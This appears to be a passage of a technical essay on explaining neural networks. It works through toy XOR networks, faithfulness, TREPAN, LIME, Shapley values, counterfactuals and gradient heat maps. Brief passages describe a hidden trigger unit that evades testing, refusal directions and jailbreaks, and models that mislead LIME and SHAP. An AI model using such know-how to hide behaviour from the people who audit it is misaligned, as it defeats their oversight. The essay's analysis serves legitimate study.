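# Explaining neural networks from their weights and outputs: methods, evidence and limits

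## What a trained network lets us examine, and what an explanation can claim

A neural network is a function made of many small arithmetic steps. It takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and produces numbers that people read as an answer, such as a label for the photograph. A training procedure sets the constants in these steps by trial and correction on a large set of examples, so nobody writes down how the finished network gets from its input to its answer. Research on explaining neural networks, called explainable AI or interpretability, tries to supply some of that account. It can work from the network's answers, its constants, the values computed inside it, and the rates at which any of these change when something else changes.

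Older AI systems had less need of such research. MYCIN, a program from the early 1970s for diagnosing bloodstream infections, ran on rules that people had written by hand, and it could report which rules had contributed to a diagnosis. A trained network has no such written rules, though by the 1990s researchers were trying to extract rules from trained networks. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) traces the later steps, from scores for the parts of an input that most influenced an answer, to small classifiers that read information from inside a network, to attempts to recover the algorithm itself. Most of the growth is recent. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) found 4 works on interpretable machine learning in one large database for 2014, and 960 for 2024.

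A *post-hoc explanation* is an account of a trained model's behaviour that a separate procedure produces after training. *Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to find the internal steps by which a network computes its outputs. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka define it as studying the inner computations and "translating them into human-understandable algorithms". They also class it as post-hoc because it starts from a trained network, so the usual contrast between the two terms is a little loose. People who draw that contrast mean that most post-hoc methods relate outputs to inputs, while mechanistic interpretability examines the computation in between.

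### Units, layers and training

Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Speech and Language Processing*, build a network up from its smallest part, the unit or neuron. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, sums the products and adds one more constant, the bias:

z = w1·x1 + w2·x2 + … + wn·xn + b

It then applies a non-linear function to z, and the result is the unit's *activation* for that input. A very common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Units that act in parallel on the same inputs form a *layer*. The activations of one layer are the inputs of the next, and a layer between the input and the output is a hidden layer. Without the non-linear function, each layer would only multiply and add, so two layers in a row could be replaced by a single layer with different weights.

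Training starts from small random weights. A loss function measures how far the network's output is from the right answer as a single number. The *gradient* of the loss gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight alone changed slightly. An algorithm called backpropagation computes this gradient by working backwards through the layers with the chain rule. Training then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process many times. After training, the weights (a term that usually includes the biases) stay fixed, while the activations are computed anew for every input. With the weights fixed, the chain rule also gives the gradient of the output with respect to the *inputs*, which is how fast the output would change if one input changed. Several explanation methods use this gradient.

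### Two networks with the same answers

The two networks below are small enough to check by hand. Each has two inputs, a hidden layer of two ReLU units, and an output that is a plain weighted sum.

- **Network A:** h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2), h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1), y = h1 + h2
- **Network B:** h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), y = h1 − 2·h2

| Input (x1, x2) | A: h1, h2 | A: y | B: h1, h2 | B: y |
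|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0, 0 | 0 | 2, 1 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0, 0 | **0** | 1, 0 | **1** |

Both networks compute "exclusive or" (XOR) on the four possible pairs of binary inputs, giving 1 when exactly one input is 1 and 0 otherwise. Minsky and Papert proved in 1969 that a perceptron, a single unit with a yes-or-no output, cannot do this, because no straight line separates the two pairs that should give 1 from the two that should give 0. Network B uses the weights of a solution that Jurafsky and Martin take from an earlier textbook, but their version also applies a ReLU to the output.

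A and B give the same outputs on the four binary inputs but compute them differently. In A, one hidden unit gives the amount by which x1 exceeds x2, the other gives the amount by which x2 exceeds x1, and the output is their sum, the absolute difference |x1 − x2|. In B, the first hidden unit gives the total x1 + x2, the second gives any excess of that total over one, and the output is the total minus twice the excess. At (0.5, 0.5), A outputs 0 because the inputs are equal, while B outputs 1 because their total is exactly one. The networks agree along all four edges of the square whose corners are the binary inputs, and they disagree everywhere inside it, by twice the distance to the nearest edge.

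### Why having every number is not yet an explanation

Anyone with a copy of a network can read every weight exactly, record every activation and rerun any input as often as they like. Biologists have nothing close to this access. Yet *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019) notes that although fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and students come to understand those lines well, nobody can say how the trained network tells a cat from a dog except by pointing at its weights and elementary operations. Later research has partly explained how some networks work, and it needed no new access, because the weights and activations could already be read in full in 2019.

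Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, locate the gap using three levels of analysis from the vision researcher David Marr. The computational level covers what a system computes and why, the algorithmic level covers the procedure and the representations it works on, and the implementation level covers how a physical device carries the procedure out. For a neural network, the implementation is matrix multiplication on a chip, which people understand essentially completely. The gap is in their knowledge of the other two levels. On binary inputs, A and B have the same description at the computational level (report whether exactly one input is on) but different ones at the algorithmic level (A compares, B counts). A reader can work out from A's weights that it computes an absolute difference in a minute, because only six of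 those weights are nonzero. With billions of nonzero weights, working out what the network computes is the main difficulty.

A good explanation, on their account, is also a kind of compression. The words "absolute difference" describe A's output on infinitely many inputs, and someone who understands them can predict its output on a new input. But an explanation must also be understandable, and a zip file is shorter than the original without being easier to understand. A and B are easier to explain than most real networks are likely to be, because each of their hidden units has a job we can name. Ayonrinde and Jaburi expect that the meaningful variables of a real network, its features, are generally not single neurons or weights, so researchers have to posit features and then test for them, much as physicists did with subatomic particles.

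### Five kinds of claim

People say that they can "explain" a network on the strength of quite different achievements. The claims behind the word fall into roughly five kinds:

1. **Behaviour:** how the network responds to other inputs.
2. **Dependence:** which inputs an output depends on.
3. **Information:** what one could read off the activations.
4. **Mechanism:** how the network computes the output.
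5. **Completeness:** that the account has left out nothing relevant.

The first kind of claim is about behaviour. Someone who has seen only the four binary answers might propose that the network returns 1 exactly when its inputs differ. On other inputs this is false for both networks, since A gives 0.1 at (0.5, 0.4) and B gives 1 at (0.5, 0.5). Claims about behaviour are easy to test, and one further query is enough to tell A from B, but there are always more inputs to test. The textbook's version of B, which has an extra ReLU, agrees with B at every point of the square, but at (2, 2) B gives −2 and the textbook's version gives 0.

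Saying that a network's output "depends on x2" is not very informative unless we specify the change in x2. At (0.6, 0.2), A gives 0.4 and B gives 0.8. If x2 increases slightly, A's output falls and B's rises. We could also measure an input's contribution by replacing it with 0 and seeing how the output changes. On binary inputs, this test cannot distinguish the two networks, because every replacement produces another binary input, where A and B agree.

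The hidden layers of A and B hold different information. A's hidden activations differ for (0, 1) and (1, 0), so an observer could tell from them which input was larger. But they are 0, 0 for both (0, 0) and (1, 1), so an observer couldn't recover the total of the inputs. B's hidden activations reveal the total but are the same for (0, 1) and (1, 0). Being able to read information from a hidden layer doesn't show that the network *uses* it. A's output is h1 + h2, which stays the same if the two values are swapped. A small classifier called a probe could therefore learn to read "x1 is larger" from A's hidden layer without error, even though this information makes no difference to A's output.

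The same problem arises in real networks. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) discuss refusal, where a language model declines a harmful request. If activations at some layer predict whether the model will refuse, a researcher can say that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes refusal, because something earlier in the network could be causing both the activations and the refusal. They also cite work in which a probe was highly accurate, but pushing the activations along the direction it had found did not reliably change what the model did.

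To support a claim about mechanism, we need an intervention, a deliberate change to an internal value. If we give both networks the input (1, 1) and hold h2 at 0, B's output rises from 0 to 2, as we would expect if h2 cancels the excess. A's output doesn't change, because h2 was already 0. An intervention can therefore distinguish the two networks on an input where their outputs are identical. In the refusal case, Joshi and colleagues accept the conclusion that changing these activations changes refusal under the conditions tested. But they say this result doesn't justify calling the activations "*the* refusal mechanism" or making predictions about new jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a refusal).

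Their scheme is Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which runs from association through intervention to counterfactuals, or what would have happened on the same input had something been different. Evidence from one rung is not enough to support claims on the next. They hold that counterfactual claims about language models remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. That sounds too strong, because anyone can rerun the program with one activation changed, as was done by holding h2 at 0 on (1, 1). The difficulty seems to be identifying what was changed. In B, h2 plainly stands for the excess over one, but in a language model a changed activation may carry several things at once. If two of them, such as sentiment and topic in their example, always vary together in the data, nothing learned from that data can separate them.

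The last property is completeness. We can prove that the explanation of A covers every input, because ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z) = |z| for every number z. Suppose someone adds a third hidden unit to B, ReLU(x1 + x2 − 10), and multiplies its activation by 100 in the output. On every input that totals 10 or less, the new unit's activation is 0, so B's answers and other activations are the same as before, and switching the unit off changes nothing. Only someone who reads the weights, forces the unit on, or happens to try inputs that total more than 10 will find it. Saying that a network contains no hidden trigger is a claim of completeness, and an explanation can be right about everything it covers and still not support that claim.

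### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation can convince its readers and still be wrong about the network. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two properties that earlier papers had often conflated. *Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation reflects the process by which the model reached its output, and *plausibility* is how convincing people find it. They give the example of a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's actual reasoning. In that case, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome.

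They also describe an imaginary system that highlights words in a text to explain its answers. It highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would do better with this system than without it, because silly-looking highlights would warn them off the wrong answers, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model decided. So neither users' performance nor their approval can measure faithfulness. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and treats the pursuit of plausibility as an ethical issue in its own right.

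It is less clear what to measure instead. Jacovi and Goldberg identify, without endorsing, one assumption behind existing tests, which is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. A and B are a counterexample when the inputs are binary. Any method that correctly described A as comparing and B as counting would do worse on a test built on this assumption. The assumption does hold for this pair if "the same predictions" means the same on all inputs, but nobody tests a real network on all inputs.

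Ayonrinde and Jaburi avoid this problem by distinguishing two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is *behaviourally* faithful if it produces the same outputs as the model, and *explanatorily* faithful to the extent that its intermediate values match the model's activations, layer by layer. As an explanation of A, B's recipe is behaviourally faithful on the four binary inputs. It is not explanatorily faithful at (1, 1), where its hidden values are 2 and 1 and A's are 0 and 0. Explanatory faithfulness can be tested only if the explanation is detailed enough to run, which fits their general requirements for mechanistic interpretability. A companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), lists four: an explanation must concern the network itself, refer to real entities within it, give a step-by-step causal chain, and make predictions that could turn out false. "A adds the two one-sided differences"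 meets all four, but "The network returns 1 when its inputs differ" does not, because it refers to nothing inside the network.

We know the true process in A and B, so explanations of them are easy to check. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that complex models usually have no such ground truth. The gap also remains for the explanations that language models write about their own answers. According to *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), existing tests examine the text and the model's behaviour, but none checks whether the real cause of the answer plays any part in the computation that produces the explanation.

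Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that a strictly faithful explanation is possible, because an explanation approximates the model and will therefore be wrong for some input. They suggest asking instead how faithful an explanation is, for which models and tasks, and over which region of inputs. For example, "the output is the sum of the inputs" is exactly right for B when the inputs total between 0 and 1, but it is a poor account of B as a whole.

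## Explaining a network by its answers: surrogate models, Shapley values and counterfactuals

Some methods explain a network by submitting inputs and summarising the pattern in its outputs. They don't examine the network's internals, so they work on any model that accepts queries, and researchers call them *model-agnostic*. The summary may be a *surrogate model*, a simple model that imitates the network's outputs; an *attribution*, which scores each input feature's contribution to one output; or a different input that would have changed the output.

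A method that relies only on outputs will explain two networks in the same way if they give the same output on every input it submits. For example, if it submitted only binary inputs, it would miss the difference between networks A and B, which agree on those inputs although A compares and B counts. Such methods can support claims about behaviour and dependence, and most of the arguments about them concern which inputs to submit.

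### A decision tree grown from a network's answers

*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) presented TREPAN, an algorithm that turns a trained network into a decision tree. A decision tree is a series of tests on the input, where each outcome leads to another test or to a final class. Ordinary algorithms build the tree from a fixed set of labelled examples. Each test divides the examples among its branches, so the tests near the bottom are chosen using very few examples. TREPAN avoids this shortage by generating new examples and using the network to label them.

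To choose a test at some point in the tree, TREPAN gathers at least 1,000 examples, real or invented, that satisfy all the tests above that point. It then looks for the test that best separates the classes. A test can have the form "at least 2 of these 3 conditions hold", which often says in one line what would take several single-feature tests. TREPAN next extends the tree wherever it has most to gain, which it estimates by multiplying two numbers: the share of inputs that reach a given point, and the share of those on which tree and network disagree. It stops when the examples at a point almost all belong to one class, or when the tree reaches a size limit. Craven and Shavlik set the limit at 15 tests and compared the results with C4.5, a standard algorithm that learns a tree directly from the data:

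| Data set | Network accuracy | C4.5 tree accuracy | TREPAN tree accuracy | TREPAN's agreement with the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters (DNA) | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein coding (DNA) | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

The trees that TREPAN grew from the networks' answers were more accurate than the trees that C4.5 grew from the data, but less accurate than the networks themselves. The last column shows how often the tree and the network agree, which Craven and Shavlik call fidelity. Two classifiers that are both usually right will usually agree, even if they reach their answers in different ways. If the network and the tree for promoters made unrelated errors, they would still agree on about 80% of cases, so 85.7% is not much evidence that the tree captures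 what is specific to the network. For heart disease, the same calculation gives about 72%, so the actual figure of 94.1% is much stronger evidence.

TREPAN invents examples by drawing each feature at random from that feature's values in the training data. It ignores the other features except where tests higher in the tree impose conditions, so it can query the network about patients who could not exist. Most of the methods below have the same problem.

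### LIME: a simple model near one input

A tree with 15 tests has little chance of imitating a large image classifier everywhere. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed imitating it only in the neighbourhood of one input. Their method, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), has four steps:

1. Describe the input as a list of parts that can be present or absent, such as the words in a text or patches of similar pixels in a photograph.
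2. Remove random sets of parts, by deleting the words or greying out the patches, and record the network's output for each altered version.
3. Give each altered version a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original.
4. Fit a linear model to the weighted results using only a few parts, and report its coefficients as the explanation.

In symbols, LIME looks for the surrogate g, within a class G of simple models, that minimises

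L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L(f, g, π) = Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here f is the network, z is an altered input and z′ is its list of present and absent parts. The sum L measures how badly the surrogate fits, and Ω penalizes complexity. For linear surrogates, Ω limits the number of nonzero coefficients to K. The weight is π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is the distance from the original input x and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood.

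The coefficients depend on σ, which somebody has to choose. Take the input (1, 1), where A and B both output 0, and let "absent" mean that an input becomes 0. The four versions are (1, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), with outputs 0, 1, 1 and 0. Suppose we submit each version once, use straight-line distance, and fit a linear model with both inputs. If the neighbourhood is very wide, all four versions count equally and both coefficients are 0. With σ = 1, both are about −0.46. As σ shrinks, they approach −1. All these results are correct, because removing one input from (1, 1) raises the output by 1, while over all four versions neither input has a consistent effect. But a reader who receives "0, 0" or "−1, −1" without the value of σ can't tell which of these facts the coefficients describe.

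Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on models simple enough that they knew which features each prediction used. They trained classifiers of book and DVD reviews to use at most ten features for any one prediction, and LIME's explanations recovered more than 90% of those features. This is a proper test of faithfulness, but the models that most need explaining are much more complex.

The LIME paper's most useful example is a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism". It was right on 94% of test messages but only 57.3% of web pages about the same two subjects. LIME showed that the classifier's predictions depended on words such as "Posting", which has nothing to do with religion. That word appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. Once LIME had identified such words, anyone could confirm the problem by counting them,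 without having to trust LIME.

LIME can also fail outright. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". No list of present and absent patches can explain that label, because the tone is in every patch. A linear surrogate may also fit badly if the network's output is highly nonlinear even close to the input. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well the surrogate fits on the altered inputs and reporting the result with the explanation. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) adds that fitting LIME has its own sources of uncertainty, which a single list of coefficients does not show.

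### Shapley values and SHAP

LIME's weights are a matter of judgement, whereas Shapley values are attractive because they seem to follow from principles. Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a group's earnings among its members. When they are used to explain a network, the input features are the members and the network's output is the earnings. *shapr* (2025), which describes a software package for computing Shapley values, credits Štrumbelj and Kononenko with first using them to explain model predictions, in 2010.

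Let v(S) be the output when only the features in the set S are "present". With n features in all, the credit that goes to feature i is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. There is an easier way to think about it. Put the features in a random order and add them one at a time. Each feature earns the change in output that occurs when it joins, and its Shapley value is its average earnings over all possible orders.

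The formula still needs a meaning for "absent". The simplest is to choose a reference input, the *baseline*, and give each absent feature its baseline value. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, call the result Baseline Shapley. Among the conditions, or axioms, that it satisfies are these:

- **Dummy:** a feature that never affects the output gets no credit.
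- **Efficiency:** the credits add up to the output for the input minus the output for the baseline.
- **Linearity:** if a model is the sum of two others, its credits are the sums of theirs.
- **Symmetry:** if the model treats two features alike, and they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal credit.

Networks A and B have only two inputs, so there are only two orders to average. To explain the output at (1, 0) with baseline (0, 0), start from the baseline, where the output is 0. If x1 joins first, the output rises to 1, and adding x2 changes nothing because x2 is 0 in both the input and the baseline. If x2 joins first, nothing happens until x1 raises the output to 1. In both orders x1 earns 1 and x2 earns 0. Other cases work the same way:

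| Input | Baseline | Credit to x1 | Credit to x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

Changing the baseline from (0, 0) to (1, 1) moves all the credit at (1, 0) from x1 to x2, with the network and the input unchanged. This happens because (1, 0) differs from the first baseline only in x1 and from the second only in x2. In the last row, each input contributes 1 if it is added first and −1 if it is added second, which averages to 0. Switching off either input at (1, 1) would change the answer, so it would be wrong to read these zeros as meaning that neither input matters there.

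Every number in the table is the same for both networks, so the credits can't reveal which mechanism produced the output.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, turned Shapley values into a family of practical methods called SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). They studied explanations that assign each feature a number and add the numbers up, as LIME's do, and proved that only Shapley values satisfy all three of the following conditions. The numbers must add up to the model's output (local accuracy), missing features must get zero (missingness), and if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of the other features, its number must not fall (consistency).

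They also found the weights that make LIME's fitting procedure return Shapley values. A version with s of its M parts present gets the weight

(M − 1) / [ C(M, s) · s · (M − s) ]

where C(M, s) is the number of ways of choosing s parts out of M. The weight is infinite when all the parts are present or all are absent, which forces the surrogate to match the network exactly in those two cases. At (1, 1) in our example, the two coefficients must then add up to 0, and by symmetry each of them is 0, as in the last row of the table. In this sense a Shapley value is a LIME coefficient with the weights fixed in advance. The meaning of "absent", though, is still open.

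### What stands in for an absent feature

Lundberg and Lee defined v(S) as the model's average output over inputs that share the known features, so the missing features take values that are likely given the known ones. This average is hard to compute, so they offered two approximations. The first assumes the features are independent and fills in the missing ones with values from the whole dataset. The second also assumes the model is linear and replaces the missing features with their averages.

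The second shortcut goes wrong on A and B. If the four binary inputs are equally common, both networks output 0.5 on average. But the average input is (0.5, 0.5), where A outputs 0 and B outputs 1. If we explain (1, 0) from that baseline, A's inputs get half a unit of credit each and B's get none. If we instead average the credits over all four binary baselines, each input gets a quarter of a unit in both networks. Using the average input as the baseline distinguishes A from B only because it leads to queries where their outputs differ. A third network that computed the same absolute difference as A by other steps would get the same credits as A from every baseline.

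People often use Shapley values because of the uniqueness theorem. Sundararajan and Najmi argue that there are so many ways to define v that the theorem is "meaningless" as a reason to prefer any one of them. I think this is only partly right, because the theorem does determine how to divide the credit once v is chosen. But it doesn't determine how to choose v, and the table above shows that the result can depend entirely on that choice. Other attribution methods also depend on such choices. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites an experiment with Integrated Gradients, a gradient-based method, in which replacing an all-zero baseline with the average input reversed the sign of the credit for most features.

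Correlated features make the choice harder. If a model predicts house prices from floor area and number of bedrooms, filling in absent features from the whole dataset will sometimes give it a nine-bedroom house the size of a studio flat. *shapr* warns that this practice, which gives *marginal* Shapley values, can mislead when features depend strongly on each other, because the model's output for such a house has little practical relevance. *Conditional* Shapley values avoid the problem by filling in only values that are plausible given the known ones, as Lundberg and Lee's original definition requires.

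But conditional values can give credit to features that the model ignores. Sundararajan and Najmi construct a model that outputs y² and ignores x. In their data, x and y are almost always small, and on the rare occasions when x is 5, y is 5 too. The output is then 25, about 22.5 above the average. Knowing that x is 5 is enough to infer that y is 5, so the conditional Shapley value gives x half of the 22.5. An auditor checking whether the model used x, perhaps because the law forbade it, would wrongly conclude that it did.

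They found the same thing with real data on 442 diabetes patients. Their linear model used only three of the ten features, but conditional Shapley values computed directly from the training data also gave credit to the other seven, while Baseline Shapley gave them none. The conditional values were also fragile. Adding a tiny amount of random noise makes every patient's measurements unique, so any single measurement identifies the patient. All ten features then get identical credit, regardless of how the model uses them.

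It seems best to treat baseline and marginal Shapley values as measuring something different from conditional ones. *InstaSHAP* (2025) reports earlier findings that baseline and marginal methods overemphasise the algebra of the model at the expense of the statistics of the data. That emphasis suits somebody who wants to know what the model itself responds to. Conditional values are more useful to somebody who wants to know what information in the world predicts the model's output, but they are harder to get because the required distribution is typically unknown and researchers have to estimate it for many different sets of features (*Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, 2026). Besides the random and conditional options, *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) lists generating the absent values from a causal model of the data, which requires knowing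 what causes what.

Computing Shapley values exactly also takes many queries, because each additional feature doubles the number of feature sets. With 30 features there are more than a billion sets, so software usually works from a random sample, and two runs can rank the features differently. Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, address this with hypothesis tests that guarantee, with high probability, that the top-ranked features would also rank at the top with unlimited sampling. The tests don't assess whether the baseline was sensible.

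A model can also deceive these methods: Sawant and Krejčí note that biased models can mislead both LIME and SHAP.

### The smallest change that flips the answer

A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change to the input, usually the smallest one, that would have produced a different answer, and it gives no scores. For example, "The bank would have approved this loan if the applicant's income had been £3,000 higher." Formally, it is the input z closest to the original input x for which the network gives a different label, where "closest" might mean that the changes to the individual features have the smallest total.

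We can try this on A and B by calling a network "on" when its output is above 0.5 and "off" otherwise. Both networks are on at (1, 0). If only binary inputs are possible, the smallest changes that turn either network off are setting x1 to 0 or x2 to 1. If the inputs can take any value, the smallest total change is 0.5 for both, and lowering x1 to 0.5 works in both. Some other changes of that size turn off only one network. Lowering x1 to 0.75 while raising x2 to 0.25 turns A off, because the difference between its inputs falls to 0.5, but B's output stays at 1 because the total hasn't changed. Raising x1 to 1.5 turns B off but increases A's output to 1.5.

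Many counterfactuals may lie at the same distance from an input, and a user who is shown one of them doesn't see that the method chose it over the others. The change may also be impossible or invisible. An applicant can't become younger, and the smallest change that flips an image classifier's answer may be a pattern of pixels too faint to notice. To get useful answers, people have to restrict the search to realistic changes. This raises the correlated-features problem again, because a realistic change to one feature often changes others.

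Even so, a counterfactual answers a clearer question than an attribution does. In *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024) argue that an explanation is a kind of statistic. It summarises a complicated function in a few numbers, much as an average summarises a data set, and it is useful only if we know which question it answers. A counterfactual meets this condition because it shows what would need to change to get a different prediction for one input, though not necessarily for any other. Attribution methods are all supposed to show which features are "important", but their results differ so much that they can't all be measuring the same thing.

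### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau and co-authors, 2022; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024) gives the most general result against attributions. It concerns methods that are *complete* and *linear*. Completeness is another name for the efficiency condition, which requires the credits to add up to the output minus the baseline output, or minus the average output if the baseline is a distribution. Linearity is the condition from the list above. SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy both. LIME with its usual weights generally doesn't, since its coefficients need not add up to that difference.

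The theorem also assumes that the model comes from a moderately rich class, roughly one whose models are flexible enough to behave one way near an input and quite differently further away. Neural networks easily meet this condition. Under these assumptions, such an attribution can do no better than random guessing for inferring how the model behaves.

The core of the proof is easier to see with two very small networks, each with a single input:

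- **Network C:** y = ReLU(x)
- **Network D:** y = 3·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 0.5)

Both networks output 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1. With baseline 0, any method that satisfies completeness must therefore give x a credit of 1 at x = 1 in both networks. But when x rises from 1 to 1.1, C's output rises to 1.1 and D's falls to 0.9.

Suppose we use a rule to decide, from the credit alone, whether raising x would raise the output. The credit is the same for C and D, so the rule must answer "yes" with the same probability p for both. It is then right about C with probability p and about D with probability 1 − p. These add up to 1 for any p, so the rule's average accuracy over C and D is 1/2, the same as a coin toss.

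The general argument is the same. Completeness ties the credit to what the model does at the baseline, or across the baseline distribution, which may be far from the input. In a rich class of models, we can keep the model's behaviour near the input fixed and change it elsewhere until the credit takes the value we want. Linearity extends this to models with many features, because we can build them by adding functions of one feature, and their credits also add.

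Bilodeau and co-authors apply the result to several uses of attributions, including describing how the model responds to small changes, finding out whether it relies on a spurious feature (such as the word "Posting" above), and advising people on what to change to get a better decision.

The theorem proves that attributions can fail in this way, but they don't always. Suppose we know that a model is linear and its features are independent. The SHAP credit for a feature is then its weight times the difference between its value and its average value. Unless that difference is zero, we can divide the credit by it to recover the weight, whose sign gives the direction of the feature's effect. The sign of the credit alone isn't enough, because a positive weight produces a negative credit when the value is below average. Real networks presumably lie somewhere between this case and the worst case,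 and the theorem doesn't establish where. Anyone who infers local behaviour from a SHAP value is therefore relying on some further assumption about the network, which they ought to state and check.

Bilodeau and co-authors propose deciding exactly what we want to know and then querying the model about it directly. For C and D, one query at x = 1.1 is enough to tell whether raising x raises the output. The researchers show that once the task is defined, repeated queries can outperform many more complicated attribution methods. Defining the task is usually harder than running the queries. To find out whether a classifier relies on snow in the background, we have to decide what counts as removing the snow and what should replace it, which is the problem of the absent feature again. But here the choice is explicit, and anyone who disagrees with it can rerun the queries with a different one.

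*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different impossibility result, that attributions to single features cannot represent even some very simple functions when the features form one correlated group. It proposes giving credit to groups of features instead. It also says that Bilodeau and co-authors offer no clear suggestions for what to do next. That seems unfair, because they recommend querying the model directly, although doing so abandons attributions, which *Sum-of-Parts* tries to repair.

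Defenders of attributions can reply that the theorem only shows attributions failing at a task they were never meant to perform. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues similarly that different baselines correspond to different questions and so rightly give different results, and that the fault lies with researchers who don't report their baseline or who present one result as the only true one. By the same reasoning, a credit of 1 for x in both C and D correctly describes the step from 0 to 1 and was never meant to describe the step from 1 to 1.1.

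I think this reply is sound, but people who look at a SHAP chart commonly want to know what the model would do if something were different, and on this reply the chart doesn't tell them. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, goes further and argues that someone who challenges a LIME or SHAP explanation is challenging an approximation that has no formal relationship to the model. This is too strong for exact Shapley values, since the model's outputs and the choice of v determine them completely. But they do lack a relationship to the steps the model took to reach its output, as A and B show.

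Sometimes people are asking the narrower question. If a bank wants to know why one applicant scored lower than another, the second applicant is a natural baseline, and Baseline Shapley divides the whole difference between the two scores among the features. A few more queries to the model would be more useful to the rejected applicant, who wants to know what to do next.

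## Tracing an answer back to the input: gradients and heat maps

The gradient of a classifier's output with respect to its input measures how the output responds to a small change in each input number. Anyone who has the network's weights can calculate the whole gradient in one backward pass. Estimating it by queries alone would require about one altered input for each number, or about 150,528 altered copies of a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. Researchers usually display the gradient as a *heat map* or *saliency map*, a picture in which the brightest pixels have the highest scores. Many later methods also produce heat maps but calculate the scores differently.

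### What the gradient measures

A gradient depends on both the weights and the particular input. In a ReLU network, a hidden unit passes small changes on, multiplied by its weights, if its sum is above 0, and blocks them if its sum is below 0. The input therefore determines which units are active, and the weights of those units determine the gradient.

At the input (0.9, 0.2), only the first hidden unit in network A is on, so the gradient is that unit's input weights, (1, −1). In network B both units are on, and both have input weights (1, 1). The output is the first unit minus twice the second, so the gradient is (1, 1) − 2·(1, 1) = (−1, −1). At (0.5, 0.2) the inputs sum to less than one, so B's second unit is off and the gradient is (1, 1), although no weight has changed.

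These gradients show how each network's output depends on its input, but only for small changes to this input. Raising x1 by 0.01 would raise A's output by 0.01 and lower B's by the same amount. For larger changes, the gradient can mislead. Setting x1 to 0 lowers B's output from 0.9 to 0.2, even though B's negative gradient suggests that the output would rise. The gradients also don't show that A compares and B counts, because any network with the same outputs around this input would have the same gradient.

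Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used gradients to make heat maps for image classifiers. They reasoned that near a given image the network behaves like a linear model, S(I) ≈ w·I + b, where I is the image, S is the score for a class and w is the gradient. In a linear model, the size of a pixel's weight shows how strongly that pixel affects the score. For each pixel, they took the absolute value of the gradient in each colour channel and kept the largest. Taking the absolute value removes the sign, so at (0.9, 0.2) A and B get identical heat maps, with a value of 1 for every input.

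They also used the maps to locate objects in photographs, with a network trained only on labels, not marked positions. Its error rate in a 2013 competition was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which had trained on the positions. So strong gradients fall on the object often enough to help locate it. But the method also used the photograph's colours to fill out each object's outline, so the error rate doesn't depend on the heat maps alone.

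### Integrated Gradients

The gradient can be 0 for an input that affected the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). Its output climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, even though the output is higher than at x = 0.

Their remedy, *Integrated Gradients*, averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x, and multiplies the average by how far each feature has moved:

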